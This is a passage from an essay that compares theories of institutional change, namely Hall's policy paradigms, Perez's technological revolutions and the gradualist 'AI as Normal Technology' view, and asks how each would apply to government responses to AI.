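In *Beyond Continuity* (2005), Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen disputed the shared assumption that big changes come in bursts, arguing that institutions often change fundamentally through many small steps. New rules can grow up beside old ones and gradually replace them. Officials can turn an old institution to new purposes. An institution can also stop doing its job because nobody updates it as conditions change, which they call drift. In the United States, for instance, many people lost employer health insurance as firms offered less of it, though Congress never decided to abandon the old system.

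Drift is a serious problem for Hall's scheme because the scheme classifies decisions. A government that decides nothing makes no change of any order, yet its policy may end up serving a different purpose. Hall's defenders can answer that the official goal has stayed the same and that a later crisis might still force the government to admit the policy no longer serves it, but this answer works only if such a crisis comes.

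Some of the dispute concerns how to measure change. Béland and Powell stress that judging change requires a time frame and a criterion for what counts as significant. Thirty years of small amendments look like continuity if one compares consecutive years, but like a transformation if one compares the first year with the thirtieth.

Oliver and Pemberton, in *Learning and Change in Twentieth-Century British Economic Policy*, tested Hall's model on about seventy years of British policy, the case Hall himself had used, and found that paradigms often change only in part. Britain took more than a decade to adopt Keynesian policy. In the 1930s the Treasury borrowed Keynesian instruments, such as a more active regional policy, but kept its commitment to balanced budgets. The Second World War overcame this resistance, because the state had to control much of the economy and contain the resulting inflation,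 and it recruited Keynesian economists to help. The budget of 1941 applied Keynesian analysis, and in 1944 the government committed itself to "a high and stable level of employment". The dispute took place inside the administration, without the kind of electoral contest Hall describes.

A change of goals could also fail. By 1960 officials and both main parties were worried about Britain's slow growth, and in 1962 the government adopted a target of 4 per cent growth a year, with a national planning council to help reach it. By Hall's definition, this new overriding goal should count as a third-order change. But ministries, unions and employers resisted the reforms that the target required, and no emergency forced them to give way. The government abandoned the target after a currency crisis in 1966. The Keynesian framework remained, with incomes policy and the planning council now part of it.

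Oliver and Pemberton also doubt that the Treasury and the Bank adopted monetarism as fully as Hall thought. The Bank persuaded ministers not to adopt direct control of the monetary base, the reform that committed monetarists most wanted, and by the mid-1980s the government had stopped taking its money targets seriously. Even so, governments kept the priorities that monetarism had justified and did not return to steering employment through public spending. Oliver and Pemberton conclude that a paradigm rarely falls without a shock from outside, and that failure alone may lead only to its revision.

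### Why the crash of 2008 did not produce a new paradigm

Before the financial crash of 2008, governments and central banks had largely trusted financial markets to price risk and correct themselves. The collapse of the banking system therefore looked like a severe anomaly, but the broad economic policy framework survived.

In 2013 the political economist Mark Blyth used this outcome to show that Hall's article can be read in two ways. In the reading Blyth calls Bayesian, after the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, policymakers abandon a paradigm because its failures pile up. In the reading he calls constructivist, events alone do not settle whether something has failed or why. People have to persuade one another, and those with authority have the advantage. Blyth argued that the two explanations cannot both be true and that the 2008 crisis supports the second. Central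 bankers, finance ministries and their economic advisers kept their positions. Within about two years, many governments were treating a crisis that had begun in private banks as a problem of excessive public debt, and cut spending in response.

Hall's defenders can reply that he never thought anomalies were enough to shift a paradigm. His sequence also requires the old experts to lose authority, and in 2008 they did not, so the model predicts what happened. This reply is sound only if we can observe the loss of authority before the policy changes. Otherwise we would be inferring the loss from the change it is meant to explain. In Britain the loss was visible beforehand, in the release of the Treasury's model in 1976 and the prime minister's decisions against the Treasury in 1977. The aftermath of 2008 also included large changes of instrument, such as central banks' huge purchases of government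 bonds, which Hall would class as normal policymaking.

### What this implies for AI

On Hall's account, the age of a technology does not determine when policy changes, so there is no equivalent of Perez's lag of twenty to thirty years. A government could keep its ideas about work or education for decades while AI spread, or replace them within a few years if they failed visibly and the experts defending them lost the public's trust.

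Employment policy shows what each order of change might involve. Most rich countries treat unemployment as temporary and aim to get people back into paid work. If AI displaced many skilled workers, a government could raise unemployment benefit, which would change the setting of an existing instrument, or introduce insurance against falling wages, which would be a new instrument. A third-order change would give up the aim that most adults get their income mainly from paid work. A long period in which output grew, skilled employment fell and retraining did not help might be the anomaly that led to such a change. Defenders of the current approach could attribute these trends to other causes, such as high interest rates or foreign competition. The outcome would depend largely on whether the government's forecasts kept failing publicly and whether people began to trust forecasts from other sources.

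Few countries, however, have had time to form a settled paradigm for regulating AI itself. Hall expected paradigms to have most force where long-serving experts run a technical field, so the nuclear case is probably a better guide to a new one. A small circle of companies and officials can claim that the subject is too technical for others, who may accept this until courts, states or legislative committees assert their own right to decide. Accidents involving AI, including those of 2026, may speed this up, but the monopoly over American nuclear policy broke before the industry's worst accident, after insiders had given critics technical arguments.

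Neither model gives much reason to expect that new rules will suit the technology. Thatcher's government chose monetarism partly for its political uses and dropped its central technique within about six years. Abrupt change in AI policy would similarly favour whichever programme already had a coherent theory and politicians willing to adopt it. If no such programme existed, a government that lost faith in its employment policy might return to the old remedies when unemployment rose, as Heath's did.

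## Perez's account of technological revolutions

Perez gives technology a large role in determining what replaces an old policy, whereas Hall, Baumgartner and Jones gave it little. She thinks governments must rebuild their institutions to suit each new set of technologies if most people are to share in the new wealth. Her account therefore covers both when institutions change and what they change into.

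### What counts as a technological revolution

In *Technological revolutions, paradigm shifts and socio-institutional change*, Perez builds her definition of a technological revolution from single innovations. She calls an innovation radical if it could not have come from improving an existing product or process. No improvement to a rayon factory would have led to nylon. Radical innovations prompt others in related areas, and together they form a technology system. Petrochemicals, for instance, led to synthetic fibres that changed clothing, plastics that changed packaging, and fertilisers and pesticides that changed farming.

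Perez defines a technological revolution as a set of technology systems that depend strongly on one another and can transform the rest of the economy and eventually society. She finds that the systems draw on the same areas of science, call for similar skills, and are often each other's main customers, so that growth in computers means growth in semiconductors. Consumers' habits also link them. Once a family has electric lighting and a refrigerator, it is easier to sell them a radio or a vacuum cleaner.

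The power to transform other industries matters more, because it separates a revolution from a merely successful new industry. In the 1970s, for example, many experts thought the car industry had matured and that all cars would soon be standard commodities, with engines made in one country and gearboxes in another. Japanese firms then showed that a different way of organising factories and suppliers, combined with information technology, could make the industry grow and innovate again.

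In 2025 Perez added the requirement that a technological revolution have a new infrastructure. In *A Conversation with Carlota Perez* (Lebdioui, 2025), she used her requirements to exclude green technologies, a popular candidate, because expertise in solar power does not make someone an expert in wind power, whereas skills in chips, software and networks reinforce one another. The tests' ability to rule something out is a strength. But she sets no threshold for how interdependent the systems must be or how much of the economy they must change, so two careful people could apply the tests and count different numbers of revolutions.

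### The five surges

Perez counts five revolutions since the 1770s. For each she names the breakthrough that opened up the new opportunities (the "big bang") and the core country or countries from which the revolution spread. The turning points in the table come from *Technological Revolutions* (Perez and Murray Leach, 2022), a survey of rival ways to divide up industrial history.

| Starting event | Key input | Main infrastructure | Organising principles | Turning point |
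|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1771: Arkwright's cotton mill opens at Cromford, England | Water power | Canals, turnpike roads | Factory production, mechanisation, saving time | 1797–1801 |
| 1829: trial of the *Rocket* locomotive for the Liverpool–Manchester railway | Coal | Railways, telegraph, universal post | Industrial cities, national markets, standard parts | 1848–50 |
| 1875: Carnegie's Bessemer steel plant opens in Pittsburgh | Steel | Steamship routes, transcontinental railways, world telegraph, electrical networks | Giant plants, vertical integration, science in industry, cost accounting | 1890–95 |
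| 1908: first Model T leaves Ford's plant in Detroit | Oil | Roads, airports, electricity in every home | Mass production, standard products, hierarchies of specialists | 1929–33 in Europe, 1929–43 in the United States |
| 1971: Intel announces its microprocessor in California | Microchips | Digital telecommunications, the internet | Networks, flexibility, niche markets, knowledge as capital | 2000–03, then from 2008 with no end date |

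The order of these events is more secure than their exact dates, some of which vary between Perez's accounts. *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages* (Perez 2012) dates the end of the first bubble to a canal panic in 1793, while the later chart starts that turning point in 1797. Perez also told Lebdioui that the third golden age was the Belle Époque of 1871 to 1914, which would put the recession of the 1890s during the prosperity instead of before it.

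In principle, a revolution takes off only when the previous one has run out of profitable improvements. The fourth revolution is an exception because it began in the United States about a decade before the third had matured in Europe. Perez uses this overlap to explain how economic leadership passed from Britain to America.

### From a cheap input to a new common sense

As a technology system ages, its new products add less than the early ones did. Household appliances began with the refrigerator and the washing machine and ended with the electric can opener and carving knife, which saturated their markets within a few years. When many systems reach this stage at about the same time, profits fall across the economy and investors look for something else to invest in.

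New technologies still have trouble spreading because shops stock the old products, repairers know them and regulations were written for them. Engineers also tend to fit a new device into the world they know. Perez recalls that manufacturers first used transistors to make radios portable, and that the early integrated circuits of the 1960s went mainly into hearing aids and a few military devices.

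A cheap input overcomes this resistance, because any manager can understand a price. Perez sets four conditions for what she calls a key input:

- it is plainly cheap and getting cheaper;
- its supply looks inexhaustible for the foreseeable future;
- almost every industry can use it;
- it makes capital and labour more powerful and less costly.

Steel met Perez's conditions for a key factor after the Bessemer and Siemens-Martin processes made it as cheap as iron. Oil met them for much of the twentieth century, then stopped meeting the first condition, low relative cost.

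Perez came to her theory through research on oil prices. In the mid-1970s she belonged to a group in Venezuela trying to explain why the price of a barrel had jumped from about $2 to $7.50. She told Lebdioui that she went through the main technologies since the car and found that everything ran on oil or electricity or contained petrochemicals. She then asked what could replace oil as the driver of innovation, and found that microelectronics was steadily getting cheaper. But Intel announced its microprocessor in 1971, before the 1973 oil shock, so expensive oil cannot have prompted the invention, although it may have made firms more willing to adopt it.

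A new infrastructure lowers costs further and widens markets. The pottery that Josiah Wedgwood's firm made in the English Midlands tended to break when mules carried it over rough roads, but canals could take it to the sea for export. Together, the cheap input and the infrastructure open opportunities for firms that make the new products and, over time, for firms in the rest of the economy. Steam engines let factories operate away from rivers. Later, electric motors let each machine run independently, whereas a single engine had previously driven them all through belts.

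Firms then discover that the equipment disappoints unless they reorganise around it. Cheap post, the telegraph and national railways, for instance, turned British banking from isolated local houses into national networks of branches. In Perez's account of the latest reorganisation, a manager trained in mass production believed there was one best way to do a job, treated labour as a variable cost, kept large stocks in case demand rose and accepted a percentage of defective goods. The new common sense is that workers can always find a better way, that their skills are capital, that goods should be made as customers order them and that none should be defective.

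These ideas make up the techno-economic paradigm. The technologies spread first, then the way of managing them, and finally general principles of good organisation that people apply to hospitals, universities and ministries. History, culture and politics influence the general principles most and the technologies least. Institutions therefore change late in each surge and vary more from country to country than factories do.

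### Finance, crash and deployment

Financiers dominate the installation period, which usually lasts two or three decades. Established firms have money and skill tied up in the old ways, while investors can move their funds to whatever they expect to be more profitable. Finance also matters for infrastructure. In a presentation, Perez (2011) pointed out that a network is not much use until it is complete, so its builders have to spend everything at the start and wait years for revenue. Few patient investors would accept those terms. A bubble attracts people who expect to profit by selling their shares to somebody else, and when it bursts, the railway or cable they funded remains.

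Installation also increases inequality, as new industries and regions grow explosively while others decline, and most of the gains go to the richest. Perez cites American figures from the economists Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez showing that the richest tenth received nearly half of all income just before the crashes of 1929 and 2007–08, compared with about a third in the 1950s and 1960s. As Perez and Murray Leach acknowledge, these figures begin in the early twentieth century, so they cover only one full surge. For earlier revolutions, the claim that inequality rises and falls with each surge rests on looser evidence, such as rural hunger in the 1790s and the Chartist protests of British workers in the 1830s and 1840s.

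The crash exposes the bubble's fraud and the unfairness of its rewards. Angry voters then press for change, wealthy people defend what they have, and governments have a chance to act. The turning points that Perez treats as finished lasted between two and 14 years, though strategy+business' *Are We on the Verge of a New Golden Age* puts the range at two to 17. Their length depends on politics. In the deployment period that may follow, producers take over from financiers in directing investment, with help from the state, and two or three decades of steadier growth reach people the boom had left behind. Perez (2021) wrote in *A Sustainable Golden Age Could Lie Ahead* that a golden age comes only if governments tilt the playing field towards it.

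### Why public bodies lag

Perez attributes her estimated lag of twenty to thirty years to the lack of competition among public bodies. Competition threatens firms but also lets them see which rivals are growing and copy what they do, whereas ministries and courts have no such rivals.

Other causes add to the delay. The people who run an institution remember that its methods worked, and some benefit from keeping those methods. They may see the new technology without connecting it to their own work. Even reformers have no proven method and must experiment while people are losing their jobs. Governments may also make a crisis worse by applying remedies designed for the old economy, as Perez thinks they did around 1929.

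Perez gave the estimate in passing, without citing measurements, and it concerns how public bodies are run. She also gives two or three decades for the wider mismatch between a new economy and the whole framework of laws and policies. The table roughly agrees with that wider claim, since the time from the starting event to the end of the turning point was 30, 21, 20 and, in the United States, 35 years. But this is weak support, because Perez chose the starting events herself, knowing how each revolution had turned out. Her example of the ministries also fits the narrower estimate poorly, since by 2009 they had still not caught up with corporations that began to reorganise in the 1970s.

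A technology that causes an obvious and specific problem can get its own regulator within a decade. Regular commercial radio broadcasting began in the United States in 1920, and Congress created the Federal Radio Commission to allocate frequencies in 1927. Perez's longer lag applies to general institutions, such as social insurance or the structure of the civil service, that nobody designed with the technology in mind.

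### One case in full: mass production

Ford intended to sell the sturdy Model T cheaply, and from 1913 built it on a moving assembly line. Perez describes mass production as applying the continuous flow of a chemical works to the assembly of identical objects. It also separated the people who planned the work from those who carried it out, as the engineer Frederick Taylor had advocated. The time needed to assemble a chassis fell from more than twelve hours to about an hour and a half, and the car's price fell from $850 in 1908 to less than $300 by the mid-1920s.

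In 1914 Ford more than doubled his workers' basic pay, to five dollars a day, and claimed that they would be able to afford his cars. Perez treats this as an early sign of the society to come. Ford also had a more immediate motive. So many men quit the monotonous work that the company was hiring several times its workforce each year. One employer's wages could not create a mass market. Ford's own workers bought a tiny share of his cars, so he needed other firms to pay well too, and no firm had a reason to raise wages to increase another firm's sales.

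The installation period peaked in the 1920s. Investors poured money into cars, housing, radio, aviation and electricity, while machinery on farms and in factories destroyed jobs. By the end of the decade, the top one per cent of American taxpayers received close to a quarter of all income. Factories could make far more than people on ordinary wages could buy. The stock market crashed in October 1929, and by 1933 about a quarter of the American workforce was unemployed.

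President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal began that year. Congress separated ordinary banking from dealing in securities, insured deposits and set up a commission to police the stock market. In 1935 it protected the right to form unions and created old-age pensions and unemployment insurance. A federal agency insured mortgages so that banks would lend over longer periods. Business opposed much of the programme, and in 1935 the Supreme Court struck down the law that let industries agree on codes for prices and wages.

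Perez suggests that this resistance was a root cause of the long stagnation, and that Americans accepted the full set of reforms only after government and industry had worked together during the Second World War. The war certainly mattered, and Oliver and Pemberton found that in Britain it also overcame the Treasury's objections to Keynesian policy. The claim about stagnation is more doubtful. American output grew quickly between 1933 and 1937, and many economists blame the sharp recession that followed on tighter budgets and tighter money, which were policy mistakes rather than signs of an unfinished institutional framework.

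By the late 1940s the new framework covered most of the industrial West. In Perez's view, each part helped to create steady demand for standardised goods:

- Legally protected unions and collective bargaining spread rising productivity into wages across whole industries, which no single employer could do.
- Pensions, unemployment insurance and public health care let families commit themselves to years of payments, since illness or a lay-off no longer meant losing everything.
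- Cheap mortgages and new roads filled the suburbs, and each suburban house needed a car and a set of appliances.
- Governments used taxes and spending to prevent slumps in demand, which are ruinous for a factory that is profitable only when it runs near capacity.
- The Bretton Woods conference of 1944 set up the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank and agreed on stable exchange rates. With a later agreement to lower tariffs, this made it safer to invest in production for export.

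Perez argues persuasively that business gained from these reforms. Lebdioui reports her summary that mass production needed mass consumption. Perez and Murray Leach add that most of the new jobs came from the way of life the new industries made possible, through work such as building houses, running shops and providing public services, rather than from the industries themselves.

It is harder to show that the technology explains why the institutions exist, because several are older than mass production. Germany introduced compulsory health insurance in the 1880s, when its chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, wanted to contain religious and political unrest, and Britain had state pensions and some unemployment insurance before the First World War. Perez accepts that some of the innovations existed earlier but argues that their adoption almost everywhere is what matters. Her theory is therefore an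 explanation of why institutions spread and became permanent, and it leaves open who invented them and why.

The boom after the Second World War also had other causes. Europe and Japan were rebuilding destroyed cities and catching up with American methods, and families were spending their wartime savings. Perez could reply that devastated countries also had cities to rebuild after the First World War, yet had no comparable boom. That reply has some merit, but the two post-war periods differed in many ways besides their institutions, and a single comparison cannot separate the effects of those differences.

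### Is this technological determinism?

When Lebdioui asked Perez whether she was a technological determinist, Perez answered "Not at all". A technology opens a range of possibilities, she said, and economic, social and political forces fight over which to pursue. Her account can seem determinist because, if every technology needs a matching set of institutions, engineers seem to be deciding how people live and governments can only adjust.

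Perez's main evidence comes from mass production. She identifies at least four orders built on it: Keynesian democracy, fascism, Soviet socialism and, in poorer countries, state-led industrial development. The Soviet government signed a contract with Ford in 1929 for help in building a car factory, so in that case the technology was the same. The Progressive Post gives an earlier example from the age of steel, when Britain kept to free trade and relied on its empire, while Germany organised its industry into cartels and the United States protected its own with tariffs.

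Some of these regimes predated the crash. Russia had been communist since 1917, and Mussolini had taken power in Italy in 1922. But the 1930s discredited the free-market alternative and brought Hitler and Roosevelt to office within a few weeks of each other, in two advanced industrial countries with mass unemployment. The best support for Perez's reply is that these two countries, with similar technology and a similar crisis, went in opposite directions.

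Yet Perez also thinks the rival orders had much in common. She lists an active central government, redistribution by the state, mass political parties, pressure for uniform consumption and a division between political leaders and technical managers. In her theory, technology shapes this shared structure, as the paradigm provides "not the goals but the forms". This claim is milder than determinism but still strong, and parts of the list are doubtful. She includes the representation of provinces, generally through direct elections, but Nazi Germany abolished its state parliaments in 1934. Mass parties also predate the Model T. The German Social Democrats had about a million members by 1914, and the spread of the vote explains such parties at least as well as the assembly line does.

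The reply also doesn't make clear what counts as a good match between institutions and technology. If Hitler's Germany and Stalin's Russia both achieved one, almost any strong state would count, and the theory gives little guidance about which institutions to expect. If only the Keynesian democracies achieved one, the theory is more informative, but technology then limits political choice more than Perez admits.

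Perez's statements differ on how much room politics has. She wrote that far more things are technically feasible than profitable, and far more are profitable than socially acceptable. On that view, society can reject much of what the market would supply. In 2025 she told Lebdioui that the profitable options are the fewest, that more are socially acceptable, and that still more are technically feasible. In that case, society may accept a good use of a technology that no firm will pay for. The second version better fits her advice that the state should use taxes, regulation and spending to make the socially useful option the most profitable one.

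Perez supports her claim that there is always a choice by citing *Power and Progress* (2023), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. They focus more than she does on who chooses. They argue that people with wealth, status and access to decision-makers steer technology according to their own vision of progress, and persuade others that this vision serves everyone. In their account, higher productivity reaches workers only if the technology creates new tasks for people as well as replacing old ones, and if workers have enough power to claim a share. Workers had little power in the first decades of Britain's Industrial Revolution, and real wages hardly rose while hours grew longer.

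Acemoglu and Johnson treat the American car industry as a case that went better. The new factories needed many mechanics, engineers and clerks, and in 1937 workers at General Motors occupied plants in Flint, Michigan, until the company recognised their union. The outcome resembles the one Perez describes, but Acemoglu and Johnson attribute it to particular conflicts that could have ended differently. They also argue that the technology itself depends on choices, since managers and engineers decide every year whether a machine will replace a worker or make the worker more useful.

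The disagreement affects when the state should try to steer a technology. Perez thinks that installation needs lightly regulated finance, so that investors can try out the technology in every direction, and that the main political choice comes after the crash. If Acemoglu and Johnson are right, much of that choice has been made by then, because firms have already designed their machines and workplaces around their owners' interests. Perez allows for part of this, and told Lebdioui that the state should protect people who lose their jobs and skills even early in a revolution. But she does not expect it to steer the technology much at that stage, which is when Acemoglu and Johnson think steering would do the most good.

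### What the account predicts

Perez's theory implies that the direction of institutional change reverses during a surge. Early on, governments withdraw, removing rules that protected the old industries and letting finance move freely. She gives the 1980s as an example, but Hall explains the same events differently. He argues that Thatcher's government broke with Keynesian policy because the experts behind that policy had lost their authority. Perez told Lebdioui that the stagflation of the 1970s was a symptom of exhausted mass production, which governments misread as a failure of the state. Both explanations may be partly true, but they lead to different forecasts. Hall's account implies that the state could return at any time if another doctrine were discredited, while Perez's implies that a large return should come only after a crash.

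After the crash, the first reforms should concern finance, because that is where the damage is most obvious. Perez lists three tasks for governments: rescuing the financial system, rewriting its rules, and shifting investment from speculation to production. She thought in 2011 that governments had overdone the rescue, had only started on the rules, and were rarely considering the shift in investment. She noted that the process took more than a decade and a major war the last time.

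While doing historical research for her next book, Perez identified three areas in which the leading countries made large changes before each golden age. She told Lebdioui that the state favoured particular directions for investment and secured the revenue and civil servants to pursue them. It also brought monopolies and finance under control, and it reversed the rise in inequality through welfare, education, health and public works. On her account, a government that had done only one of the three would not have completed its turning point.

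Perez argues that the form of new institutions should follow the methods of the most effective firms. In the present surge, in which she includes AI, she expects public bodies to become less centralised and more like networks, and to give their users more say. Perez and Murray Leach warn against designing complex hierarchies in an age of platforms, and argue that unemployment insurance is a poor safety net when few people have a job for life. Perez also thinks international bodies should change. In *The world is at a crossroads* (2025), she compares what she thinks is needed now with the founding of the welfare state, the International Monetary Fund and the United Nations.

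These predictions are firmer about what prosperity requires than about whether a government will provide it. When reform does not come, as Perez thinks it largely has not since the crash of 2000, she can blame politics and keep the theory. But if a revolution produced decades of widely shared growth while governments left the old institutions in place, Perez would be wrong about the part of her account that matters most here. Perez and Murray Leach are therefore too modest when they say that nobody can judge such frameworks correct or incorrect, because each is a way of looking at history with a particular question in mind.

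## The case that AI will change institutions gradually

Gradualists accept much of Perez's history of firms. They agree that a new technology disappoints until its users reorganise around it, which takes decades, but they doubt that a crash or a political settlement is a necessary step. They attribute the delay to the time thousands of separate organisations need to redesign their work, and they think institutions change as the work changes, sooner in some places than in others.

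### The dynamo in the factory

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow said that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David replied that an observer in 1900 might have said the same about dynamos, the machines that generate electricity. Thomas Edison had begun selling electric power in 1882, and farsighted engineers already imagined electric factories and homes. Yet in 1899 only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power for factory machinery.

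The energy analyst Warren Devine assembled figures for the whole transition in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. The first two columns below give shares of the power capacity that drove factory machines. The other two are indexes of manufacturing productivity, set to 100 in 1879.

| Year | Electric motors | Steam engines | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
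|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 78% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 81% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 65% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 39% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 16% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1909 and 1919 the motors' share of power doubled, but output per hour rose by only 12 per cent. In the next ten years it rose by 72 per cent. The First World War may distort the 1919 figure, but David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found a similar break when they left out the war years. Output per hour grew by 1.5 per cent a year from 1899 to 1914 and by 5.1 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so a few exceptional firms cannot account for the change.

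The explanation is in how factories used their motors. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Belts ran from the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows beside the shafts. The whole system turned all day, even when few machines were working, and a broken shaft could stop an entire room. The first factories to electrify kept this system and replaced only the engine with an electric motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts.

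*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) shows that this was a reasonable choice. Owners had already paid for their shafts and knew their faults. A motor let the Taftville mill use water power from a dam upriver, but it didn't save much money. Some factories divided their machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor, which typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. But energy made up at most about 3 per cent of the cost of production, so this saved less than 1 per cent of total cost.

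The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, known as unit drive. Most engineers in the 1890s advised against it except for the largest machines, because separate motors needed several times as much total capacity as one motor serving a group. But once the shafts were gone, managers could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. Cranes could carry heavy pieces through space that belts had filled, and a firm could add a department without rehanging shafting. An engineering professor, F. B. Crocker, summarised manufacturers' reports in 1901 and found that output often rose by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machines and number of workers. Those manufacturers were early enthusiasts, so the figure is probably on the high side.

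Unit drive still did not become common until the 1920s. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their products. Cheap power from utilities became widely available only in the following decade. David and Wright think the main reason for the delay was that few owners would scrap a plant that still worked. Firms mostly adopted unit drive when they needed a new factory, and the investment boom of the 1920s led many to build one. A shoe factory in Maine was still using line shafts in 1962.

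In this case, some of the rules changed before the technology did. State regulators largely replaced town governments in overseeing utilities, which helped companies build regional networks and sell power cheaply. Other changes had little to do with electricity. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. Employers hired more carefully and kept workers longer, which suited electrified plants that one careless worker could disrupt. David and Wright attribute the surge in productivity to the combination of these two largely independent developments. The dynamo is therefore good evidence that productivity gains come only after reorganisation, but weaker evidence that institutions reliably adjust once people start using a technology.

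### The productivity J-curve

Some of the delay in the statistics comes from the way statisticians keep national accounts, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology also has to retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and reorganise its departments. Economists call the results intangible capital because they last for years, like a machine, but have no physical form. National accounts include the wages for this work but leave out most of what it produces.

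Total factor productivity is output divided by the combined input of labour and capital. While firms are building intangible capital, such as new procedures, the official figure is too low because it leaves that capital out of output. Later the figure is too high because the intangible capital raises output but isn't counted as an input. Measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs steeply, roughly in the shape of a J.

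Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit a year, and no other inputs. For two years it assigns ten of them to redesign its work around a new technology. In the third year all 100 return to production and make 115 units. The redesign took 20 worker-years, so it is worth 20 units at cost. If such an asset costs its owners a quarter of its value each year, through wear and the return they could have earned elsewhere, the redesign adds 5 units to the firm's inputs in the third year.

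| Period | Units made | Official productivity | Productivity with the redesign counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 ÷ 100 = 1.00 | 100 ÷ 100 = 1.00 |
| First and second years | 90 | 90 ÷ 100 = 0.90 | (90 + 10) ÷ 100 = 1.00 |
| Third year | 115 | 115 ÷ 100 = 1.15 | 115 ÷ (100 + 5) = 1.10 |

The official figure falls by 10 per cent and then jumps by 28 per cent, while the fuller accounts show no loss at any point and a gain of about 10 per cent. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson made this kind of correction for computers and software in the United States and found that productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official level. They estimated the hidden investment from firms' stock-market valuations, reasoning that investors pay for assets that accountants miss. A stock-market bubble would inflate such an estimate, and if Perez is right, bubbles are most likely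 when a new technology is spreading.

The J-curve gives gradualists a reason not to worry about weak productivity figures in AI's early years. It also makes their view harder to test, because firms that waste money on a useless technology produce the same dip in productivity. Only the later rise distinguishes the two cases, and a government that waits for it will lose years it could have used to prepare.

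### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and whose effects depend on how people use it. The term does not mean minor, since they put electricity and the internet in the same class. They expect AI's transformative effects on the economy and society to take decades, though they present this as the median outcome, not a certainty.

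Those who expect gradual change separate four stages, each with its own speed. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is the decision of a person or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require changes to organisations, social norms and laws. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the stages with programming. A language model is the invention, and a code editor built on it is the product. People who make simple apps with the editor are early adopters, and society will have adapted when software is routinely tailored to each person. Laboratories can therefore invent new methods quickly while institutions, which change at the diffusion stage, stay much the same.

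Safety concerns slow the later stages wherever mistakes can have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier helped list about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Most used simple statistical methods that are decades old. Complex models are harder to check in advance. Epic, a hospital software company, had a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had been relying partly on doctors' own diagnoses.

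Learning from experience is slow for the same reason. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took more than two decades because each larger trial put more people at risk.

Organisations limit how quickly AI spreads even where safety matters less. Much of what a firm knows exists only in its employees' heads, so each firm has to work out for itself where AI helps. People may also have access to a tool without using it much. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey which found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but that it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

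A procedure can also contain steps that software cannot speed up. Suppose a planning authority takes 100 days to decide an application, and its officials spend 20 of them drafting reports. A system that drafts instantly cuts the wait to 80 days. The remaining days go on site visits, public consultation and committee meetings, and the authority may need a new law to shorten those. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related point about the whole economy. They do not expect AI to automate most work suddenly, because when machines take over a task it becomes cheap and people turn to the tasks that remain.

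### Later clarifications and the policy of resilience

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor renamed their newsletter AI as Normal Technology and used it to correct misreadings of their argument. They wrote that "normal" did not mean predictable, since AI companions had surprised most observers while the widely expected manipulation of elections had not happened. They also told readers not to treat a disappointing new model as support for their view, or a breakthrough as evidence against it. This is consistent, because their claim concerns what happens after a model exists. But it means that only evidence about how people use AI can test the claim, and that evidence arrives slowly.

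The newsletter also discussed the possibility that AI systems will design better AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor thought at the time that the field was nowhere close to this, but their argument does not depend on that judgement. They hold that a better design would not remove many of the limits on AI, because those limits come from regulation, customers' habits and the pace of real-world experiments. Critiques such as the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* reject both the speed limits and the slow diffusion. Their main reason for thinking that AI could advance and spread faster than earlier technologies is the prospect of automated research.

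Because they distrust prediction, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, or strengthening society's ability to absorb and recover from unforeseen harms. They contrast it with nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI in a few hands. In a follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they object that nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. They also warn that governments failing to invest in resilience may later have to take harsher and less effective measures.

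The follow-up separates this argument about misuse, which rests on society's defences, from the argument that slow diffusion will make AI's effects on the labour market gradual. The distinction matters for institutions because a criminal can attack a hospital without reorganising it. Even if labour law has decades to adjust, the police and the agencies that protect computer networks may not. Narayanan and Kapoor are expanding the essay into a book, which they plan to publish in 2027.

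### How much of the dynamo's delay applies to AI

In a longer version of his essay, David (1989) wrote that the analogy between electrical and information technology would have many limitations if readers took it very literally. The same caution applies to AI, because language models reach users over existing networks and a firm can start using one without putting up a new building. If David and Wright are right that factory owners delayed electrification mainly because their old plants still worked, the best historical evidence for slow diffusion depends on a cause that matters much less for software.

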